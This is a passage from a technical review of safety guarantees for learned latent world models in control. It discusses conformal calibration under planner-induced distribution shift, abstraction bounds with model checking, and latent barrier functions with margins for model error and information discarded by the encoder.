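Conformal limits computed from recorded data assume that deployment steps are exchangeable with the recorded ones. A planner or filter undermines this assumption because it changes which states the agent visits.

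Suppose a model's position error is 1 centimeter on open floor and 10 centimeters near hazards. In the recordings used for calibration, the car spends 2 percent of its steps near hazards, so a limit meant to cover 95 percent of errors is set at 1 centimeter. A planner then chooses the fastest route, which runs between the hazards, and the car spends 30 percent of its steps there. The error now exceeds the limit on 30 percent of steps, even though the model hasn't changed and the calibration contained no mistake.

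A filter can cause the same problem while making the car more careful. If the recordings contain no emergency braking, they don't show how wrong the model is about emergency braking, which is what the fallback policy does most. Cao and Bansal say their exchangeability assumption can fail when recovery actions are missing from the data.

Searching over many plans creates another difficulty because planners tend to favor plans for which the model is wrong, as Tian and colleagues found. Kim and colleagues state that their guarantee doesn't hold for all the candidates simultaneously. Applying it to the selected plan requires the strong additional assumption that this plan is exchangeable with the calibration data.

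### Replies to the objection

*Pixels to Proofs* states the exchangeability assumption and supports it by drawing calibration data from rollouts with varied starts and goals and by requiring the planner to stay in the in-domain region. Both measures help, but neither makes the data exchangeable. In the example above, the region includes the space between the hazards because the recorded car sometimes drove there. The region limits which states the planner may visit, but the guarantee also depends on how often it visits them and which actions it takes. The shield for pouring rice in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* uses a conformal threshold that relies on the same assumption.

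Two of the SLS² researchers had helped to develop an alternative a few months earlier. Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, call weighted conformal prediction essential for planning with learned dynamics, because execution differs from training and successive states are correlated. Their method gives more weight to calibration transitions close to the planned state and action. For a single prediction, the guarantee becomes

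$$\Pr(\text{error within the limit})\ge 1-\alpha-\sum_i \tilde w_i\,d_i,$$

where $\tilde w_i$ is the weight of calibration transition $i$. The distance $d_i$ measures how much the joint distribution of the errors would change if transition $i$ and the new one traded places. It is zero for exchangeable data. If the sum is 0.1, a nominal 95 percent guarantee drops to 85 percent. Srinivasan and colleagues derive bounds on this loss, but its actual size depends on errors in places where the designer may have no data. They tested the method on a simulated car and a quadcopter with known states, not on images.

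Another option is to weight each transition by how much more often the new policy produces it than the old one did. In the example, steps near hazards would count 15 times as much, which raises the 95 percent limit to 10 centimeters and makes it valid again. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that such ratios are hard to evaluate in high-dimensional spaces, and this has held back the use of these methods. Images and latent states are high-dimensional. Weighting also can't help with situations that are absent from the recordings.

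Huriot and colleagues avoid the assumption by using only the adaptive rule, which works for any sequence of data. However, its guarantee covers only long-run averages, and a single collision barely changes an average over 1,000 steps.

The designer could instead record new drives with the filter switched on and calibrate again. The new limit is valid for the filter that made the recordings, but applying it changes the filter's decisions and therefore the states that the car visits. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem. In its example, a pedestrian reacts to how a car drives, so every change in the car's plan can make the earlier data on the pedestrian obsolete.

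The method limits the effect of each update. It records how far pedestrians stray from their predicted paths under the current plan, calculates how much the next plan could change those paths, and enlarges the safety radius accordingly. If the calibrated radius is 1.2 meters and the new plan can shift the pedestrian by at most 0.3 meters, a radius of 1.5 meters remains valid. The car then drives with the new plan, collects new data and calibrates again.

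This gives a guarantee for every round, including those before the process settles. It requires an initial safe radius and known limits on how strongly the car and the pedestrian respond to a change in the plan. For a latent world model, the designer would need a similar limit on how much a change in policy can increase the model error. None of the latent planners and filters described here has such a limit.

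## Theorems that carry safety from the latent model to the real system

Calibration bounds the model error, and the SLS² theorem guarantees that the latent state stays inside a tube. Neither result bounds what happens to the real car, because the encoder may have left a hazard out of the latent state. A few theorems do cover the real system. Some reduce the latent space to a finite set of states, calculate the failure probability there, and bound the difference between that probability and the real system's. Others start from a barrier function that holds in latent space and derive how much safety it guarantees for the real system.

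### A latent model small enough to check

A probabilistic model checker is a program that calculates the probability of an event, such as ever entering a failure set, in a Markov decision process with finitely many states. It can't do this for camera images or for a latent state made of real numbers. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) therefore trains an encoder that outputs a short string of bits. Fourteen bits give 16,384 latent states, few enough for a model checker to handle.

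1. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy in the real environment.
2. While this policy acts, an autoencoder learns the encoder, the transition probabilities between latent states, and a simplified policy that imitates the original using only the bits.
3. The model checker calculates how likely the simplified policy is to fail in the latent model.
4. The simplified policy acts in the real environment, and the designer measures how well the latent model predicts what follows.

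The last step uses two losses from DeepMDP, a framework that Gelada and colleagues published in 2019. With $E$ as the encoder, $\hat r$ and $\hat P$ as the latent model's rewards and transition probabilities, and states and actions drawn from a distribution $\xi$, they are

$$L_R=\mathbb E_{\xi}\,\big|r(s,a)-\hat r(E(s),a)\big|,\qquad L_P=\mathbb E_{\xi}\;W\big(\text{distribution of }E(s'),\;\hat P(\cdot\mid E(s),a)\big).$$

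The transition loss $L_P$ measures the Wasserstein distance $W$ between the distribution of the encoded real next state $s'$ and the model's predicted distribution. $W$ is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. When latent states are bit strings, with distance 0 between equal strings and 1 between different ones, $W$ equals total variation. Gelada and colleagues assumed a deterministic environment so that they could estimate the loss, and Delgrange and colleagues extended the method to stochastic environments.

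### The bound and the policy it covers

Let $V(s)$ be the discounted probability that the simplified policy fails after starting from the real state $s$, where a failure after $t$ steps counts as $\gamma^t$. Let $\hat V(E(s))$ be the corresponding value in the latent model, which the model checker computes. The designer runs the simplified policy for $T$ real steps. At each one, the designer looks up the probability that the model gave to the latent state that actually followed, and averages:

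$$\hat L_P=\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Big[1-\hat P\big(E(s_{t+1})\mid E(s_t),a_t\big)\Big].$$

With the constants slightly rearranged, the theorem is that if $T\ge\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac4\delta$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\mathbb E_{s\sim\xi}\,\big|V(s)-\hat V(E(s))\big|\;\le\;\frac{\gamma\,(\hat L_P+\varepsilon)}{1-\gamma}.$$

$\xi$ is the distribution of real states that the simplified policy visits in the long run. The bound holds only for that policy and its own data, so it doesn't cover the original policy or a shielded version. With $\gamma=0.99$, reducing the sampling term to 0.05 at 95 percent confidence takes about 8.6 million steps. That count comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which requires independent samples, but consecutive steps of one drive are correlated.

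The theorem also assumes that the process keeps returning to the same states, which is reasonable when episodes restart. It makes a stronger assumption that the encoder copies the true safety label of the current state into reserved bits. These bits always indicate whether the car is inside a hazard now, but not whether one lies ahead. For a car with only a camera, this amounts to assuming a perfect failure classifier.

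The average error over visited states can be small even when the error at the state that matters is large. *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2024) proves a separate bound for the start of an episode. This bound multiplies the transition loss by the average episode length and by $1/(1-\gamma)$, a factor of 100,000 for 1,000-step episodes and $\gamma=0.99$.

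A related inequality concerns fibers. If two real states $s_1$ and $s_2$ have the same bits, their failure probabilities differ by at most

$$\frac{\gamma L_P}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac1{\xi(s_1)}+\frac1{\xi(s_2)}\right).$$

A low transition loss limits how much the encoder can confuse safe and unsafe states, but the limit is loosest for states the policy rarely visits. A dangerous state that comes up once in 1,000 steps adds a factor of 1,000 to the bound. In a continuous state space, $\xi(s)$ is usually zero for any single state, and the inequality then places no limit on the difference.

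### Losses that experiments reached

The 2021 method was hard to train because the encoder tended to map nearly everything to one or two latent states, and preventing this took several extra penalties and a special replay buffer. The training loss was also a proxy for the losses in the theorem. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023), in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, train on a loss that includes $L_R$ and $L_P$ themselves, and reach a good simplified policy up to ten times faster.

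They also let each predicted bit depend on the bits before it. Suppose the car either reaches its goal or enters a hazard, each with probability one half, and a separate bit records each event. A model that draws the two bits independently assigns probability one quarter to both events happening and one quarter to neither happening.

The table shows the results for five standard control tasks, with $\gamma=0.99$. The last column is the transition loss multiplied by $\gamma/(1-\gamma)=99$.

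| Task | Numbers in the observation | Latent states | Failure value in the model | Sampled bound on $L_P$ | Bound on the average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 512 | 0.032 | 0.400 | 39.6 |
| MountainCar | 2 | 1,024 | 0 | 0.382 | 37.8 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 8,192 | 0.002 | 0.649 | 64.3 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 16,384 | 0.070 | 0.131 | 13.0 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8,192 | 0.035 | 0.540 | 53.4 |

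Every bound in the last column is vacuous, because failure values lie between 0 and 1 and so can't differ by more than 1. For LunarLander, the bound drops below 1 only with a discount factor under 0.88, at which the failure value mostly reflects failures in the next eight steps or so. The failure values also understate the risk of failure, because discounting gives late failures little weight.

Part of the problem is that $\hat L_P$ can overestimate the true loss. Suppose the real latent state moves to one of two successors with equal probability, and the model predicts exactly that. The true loss is zero, but $\hat L_P$ is 0.5 because the model gave probability one half to whichever successor occurred. Delgrange and colleagues had noted this sensitivity to randomness in earlier work. Rounding states to bits adds such randomness even in a deterministic environment. A slowly moving cart stays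 in the same latent state for several steps, and the model can represent this only as a probability of leaving that state at each step. The models may therefore be better than the bounds suggest. The return computed in the latent model differed from the measured return by 0.04 in LunarLander and by 2.2 to 4.3 in the other tasks, but this comparison covers only reward and doesn't prove anything about failure.

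No task in the table uses images. The largest observation has eight numbers.

### From one room to many

The 2024 paper applies the same bounds to a larger problem. An agent must cross a grid world of connected rooms, each 20 by 20 cells, while avoiding moving adversaries that sometimes chase it. In training, the agent learns a latent model and a latent policy for each of the four exits. A planner then treats each room as a single step, uses the latent models to estimate the chance of getting through, and chooses which exit to take. An agent trained with plain deep reinforcement learning didn't reach the goal even with nine rooms.

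The four policies worked, within limits, in larger maps without further training. The last two columns of the table give the discounted probability of reaching the goal at $\gamma=0.99$.

| Rooms | Lives | Adversaries | Goal reached | Value in the latent model | Measured value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 1 | 11 | 55% | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| 3 × 3 | 3 | 11 | 70% | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| 5 × 5 | 3 | 23 | 49% | 0.176 | 0.008 |
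| 5 × 5 | 5 | 23 | 57% | 0.346 | 0.008 |
| 7 × 7 | 7 | 47 | 3% | 0.004 | 0.000006 |

In the second row, the predicted value of 0.434 is 43 times the observed value of 0.010, which is hard to reconcile with Delgrange and colleagues' description of the observed values as close to the predicted ones. A value of 0.434 corresponds to arriving with certainty after about 83 steps, while a value of 0.010 with a 70 percent success rate corresponds to arriving after more than 400. The agent apparently arrives much sooner in the latent model than in the real environment.

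The transition losses were between 0.48 and 0.78, so the theorem couldn't have ruled out this discrepancy. The bound for the whole map is weaker still. It has to allow for the planner sending the agent into rooms by different routes than in training, so it includes a factor equal to a probability ratio raised to the power of the number of states. With 1,000 states and a ratio of 1.01, the factor is about 21,000.

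In the 2024 version, the agent receives a stack of grids, one for each type of object, with a 1 wherever an object of that type is. A convolutional network processes the stack as it would an image, but the input already separates adversaries from walls. The published version, *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2025), reports case studies with moving obstacles and visual inputs, so abstraction bounds have now been applied to agents that learn from visual input. A useful bound still requires a transition loss well below 0.01 at $\gamma=0.99$.

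### Staying close to the policy that collected the data

The abstraction bounds hold for one fixed policy, but a learning agent keeps changing its policy. *Deep SPI* (2026) handles this by keeping each new policy close to the one that collected the latest data, so that no action becomes much more or less likely. The transition and reward losses measured under the old policy still bound the model's error under the new one, and an improvement inside the model carries over to the real environment up to a term that depends on those losses.

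Conformal planners lack this kind of limit when a new plan takes the car between the hazards. The limit works best over short stretches. If an update can raise the probability of any action by at most 10 percent of its current value, a given ten-step route becomes at most $1.1^{10}\approx2.6$ times as likely, and a 50-step route up to about 117 times as likely.

In experiments on 57 Atari games, which agents play from images, the method matched or outperformed PPO and DeepMDP. However, the "safe" in "safe policy improvement" (SPI) means that the return doesn't get worse. The theorem doesn't bound cost or the probability of a violation unless the reward captures all the safety requirements.

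### A margin for model error

Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, need no finite list of states. They start from a barrier function $\phi(z)$ on the latent space and a controller that acts on $z=E(s)$ alone. In the latent model, the controller ensures that

$$\frac{d\phi}{dt}\ge-\alpha\,\phi .$$

The rate $\alpha>0$ limits how fast $\phi$ may fall, and the limit tightens as $\phi$ approaches zero. This is the continuous-time form of the barrier condition that latent safety filters use.

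The theorem needs two more quantities. $L$ is the steepest slope of $\phi$, meaning the most it can change per unit of distance in latent space. $\gamma$ is the largest model error, and from here to the end of the section it no longer stands for the discount factor. It is the greatest difference, over all states in the region of interest, between the velocity of the encoded real state and the velocity that the latent dynamics predict. An error of this size can lower $\phi$ by at most $L\gamma$ per unit of time, so on the real system

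$$\frac{d\phi}{dt}\ge-\alpha\,\phi-L\gamma .$$

The right-hand side is zero at $\phi=-L\gamma/\alpha$, so $\phi$ can't fall below this value if it starts at or above it. A similar argument in discrete time gives the same margin.

So far the conclusion is only about $z$. To extend it to the real state, Lutkus and colleagues count a latent state as safe only if no unsafe real state has that encoding. If every latent state with $\phi\ge-L\gamma/\alpha$ is safe in this sense, the real system never enters the failure set.

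Their safety example has two vehicles that must stay at least 4.5 units apart. The real state consists of six numbers, the position and heading of each vehicle. The hand-written encoder keeps three numbers, the relative position and the controlled vehicle's heading, and the controller also knows the other vehicle's heading. Distance depends only on relative position, so the encoder discards nothing that matters for safety. A disturbance of size at most 1 acts on the controlled vehicle, which gives $\gamma=1$. With $L=1$ and $\alpha=2$ the margin is 0.5, so the filter enforces a distance of 5 to guarantee 4.5. In a simulation where the disturbance always pushed the vehicles together, the controlled vehicle reached its target without getting too close to the other.

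The researchers tested a learned encoder only on a cartpole, with a theorem about stability instead of safety. The encoder compresses four numbers into two. The theorem has the same structure as the safety theorem, except that its function has to shrink instead of staying positive. With the estimated constants, the theorem guarantees that this function falls to about 3.13 from states where it is at most 6.71. In simulation, the cartpole settled much closer to its target than this bound requires. The researchers checked the assumptions on a grid of points over approximate regions, and they acknowledge that this isn't a rigorous verification.

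Estimating $\gamma$ is generally the hard part, because it is a maximum over all states and test data show only the largest error in the sample. A designer can check a grid of values for four numbers, but cannot do the same for all possible camera images. Lutkus and colleagues leave control from images to future work and suggest using conformal prediction to estimate the error, which would replace the certain bound with a probabilistic one.

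### A second margin for what the encoder discards

The requirement that a safe latent state have no unsafe counterpart is all or nothing. In October 2026, Mootz and colleagues replaced it with a number. Let $h(s)$ be the true safety of a real state, such as the car's clearance in meters, which is negative during a violation. For every latent state $z$, the designer picks one real state $s_z$ with that encoding as a reference. The fiber margin is the most that true safety can drop below the reference among the reachable states on the same fiber:

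$$D(z)=\sup_{\text{reachable }s:\;E(s)=z}\big(h(s_z)-h(s)\big),\qquad D=\sup_z D(z).$$

It is zero if safety is constant along the fiber, and infinite in the example with the undetectable failure. The designer must also calibrate the barrier so that it never overstates the safety of the reference state, that is, $\phi(z)\le h(s_z)$.

The theorem follows in two steps. The real state shares a fiber with its reference, so its safety is at least $h(s_z)-D(z)$, and by calibration this is at least $\phi(z)-D(z)$. The barrier itself never falls below $-L\gamma/\alpha$. At all times, therefore,

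$$h(s_t)\;\ge\;\phi(z_t)-D(z_t)\;\ge\;-\Big(\frac{L\gamma}{\alpha}+D\Big).$$

The example is a variant of the system that defeated every monitor, but now the hidden quantity settles down instead of growing:

$$\dot x_1=u,\qquad \dot x_2=x_1-0.8\,x_2,\qquad h=1-x_1-0.5\,x_2.$$

The encoder keeps $x_1$ and discards $x_2$, the controller outputs $u=0$, and the latent barrier is $\phi(z)=1-z$. The system starts with $x_1=0.5$ and stays there, so the latent barrier stays at 0.5. The hidden $x_2$ starts between −0.5 and 0.8 and drifts toward $0.5/0.8=0.625$, so it never exceeds 0.8. With $x_2=0$ as the reference, the fiber margin is $0.5\times0.8=0.4$. The latent model is exact, so the true safety value $h$ is at least $0.5-0.4=0.1$. This bound is tight because a run that starts with $x_2=0.8$ has $h=0.1$ at the start.

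The margin grows if the hidden quantity settles more slowly. With a rate of 0.5 instead of 0.8, $x_2$ approaches 1 and the true safety value $h$ falls toward zero. With a rate of 0.4, $x_2$ approaches 1.25 and $h$ ends up at −0.125, which is a violation. The latent reading is 0.5 in all three cases.

### Why a negative floor is not yet safety

The lower bound in the inequality is negative unless both margins are zero. If $h$ is the car's clearance and the margins total 0.45 meters, the theorem guarantees only that the car never gets more than 0.45 meters into a hazard.

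Enforcing a stricter barrier, $\phi-(L\gamma/\alpha+D)$, fixes this. Suppose the model-error margin $L\gamma/\alpha$ is 0.05 and the fiber margin $D$ is 0.4. The filter then treats $\phi=0.45$ as the edge of the safe set. Model error can push the real system 0.05 past this edge, to $\phi=0.4$. The hidden quantity can make $h$ at most 0.4 lower than $\phi$, so $h\ge0$.

The designer then has to show again that the controller can satisfy the barrier condition at the new edge, because a car that can always avoid touching a hazard may not always be able to stay 45 centimeters away from it. If $\phi$ never exceeds 0.45, the certified region is empty.

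The designer also needs a finite value for $D$. Mootz and colleagues prove one for hidden quantities whose dependence on their starting point fades over time. If differences in these quantities shrink at a rate of at least $a$, and the visible part of the system drives them with a strength of at most $\kappa$, their size never exceeds the initial size plus $\kappa/a$. In the example, this general formula gives a fiber margin of about 1.43 instead of 0.4. That would use up the whole barrier, so a finite margin does not guarantee a useful certificate.

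For linear systems with a linear encoder and known dynamics, a designer can calculate whether safety carries over from the latent model to the real system before training a policy. The designer finds the directions in the state space that never affect the latent state, picks out those that grow on their own, and checks whether safety depends on any of them. If it depends on none, every calibrated barrier transfers with a finite margin. Otherwise, no continuous certificate exists. The result requires a few technical conditions, such as a bounded visible part. It also assumes that there are no hidden quantities that neither grow nor shrink on their own, such as the position of a freely rolling cart.

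### Sixty cartpole encoders

To see whether the two margins are small enough in practice to leave any safe region, Mootz and colleagues estimated them for their sixty learned cartpole encoders, half trained with the extra loss for recovering the cart's position. All sixty compress the cartpole's four state variables into two numbers. True safety $h$ falls from 1 at the center of the track to 0 at either end, 2 meters from the center.

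One encoder trained without the extra loss produced a controller that let the cart leave the track, so the researchers excluded it. For each of the other 59, they built a barrier from the cart position recovered from the latent state, lowered it until it no longer overstated safety at any recorded state, and subtracted both margins.

| Measure | With the extra loss | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Range of the model error $\gamma$ | 0.38 to 3.49 | 0.23 to 2.27 |
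| Average model-error margin $L\gamma/\alpha$ | 0.345 | 0.195 |
| Median fiber margin $D$ | 0.032 | 0.803 |
| Encoders with a non-empty certified region, by estimate | 29 of 30 | 0 of 29 |

Unlike the model errors, the fiber margins don't overlap between encoders with and without the extra loss. The encoders without it gave the worst pairs of recorded states nearly the same latent state, although one cart was near the center and the other about 1.5 meters away. For a typical encoder with the extra loss, the margins take up roughly 0.38 of the barrier's range, so the certified region extends at most about 1.2 meters on either side of the center.

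The count of 29 depends on the rate $\alpha$, which the designer chooses and which was 4 in the main experiment. The number of encoders with a non-empty region was 3 at a rate of 1, 19 at a rate of 2, and 30 at a rate of 8. A higher rate shrinks the model-error margin but lets the barrier fall faster, so a filter would intervene later and need to make larger corrections. For the encoders without the extra loss, the count was zero at every rate.

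That zero means the theorem can't certify any part of the track for these 29 encoders, even though all 59 controllers kept the cart on the track. The estimate may also be too strict, because lowering the barrier already covers differences among the recorded states and the fiber margin then counts them again. Still, the encoder that the researchers had set aside illustrates the danger. In the run that left the track, its barrier still had a value of 0.26 when the cart reached the end.

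The certified regions are also estimates, because the largest model error and the fiber margin come from samples. The researchers didn't build a filter that enforces the shifted barrier. The encoders took the cartpole's true state as input rather than images, and they were trained using true velocities and an expert controller with full information.

Mootz and colleagues relate their margin to measurement-robust barrier functions, an older method that Dean and colleagues introduced for learned perception. Instead of a learned latent space, this method uses an explicit estimate of the physical state and turns a bound on the estimate's error into a safety margin. A better sensor shrinks that margin but not a fiber, whose size depends on what information the encoder discards.

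To estimate $D$ for a camera, a designer would have to find scenes that the encoder maps to nearly the same latent state and measure how much their true safety differs. A simulator makes this possible because it can move one obstacle and leave everything else in place, as in the maze study's 600 pairs of scenes. On a real robot, the designer would have to know the true clearance in every recorded scene, and the recordings would have to include the rare scenes where the encoder misses a hazard.
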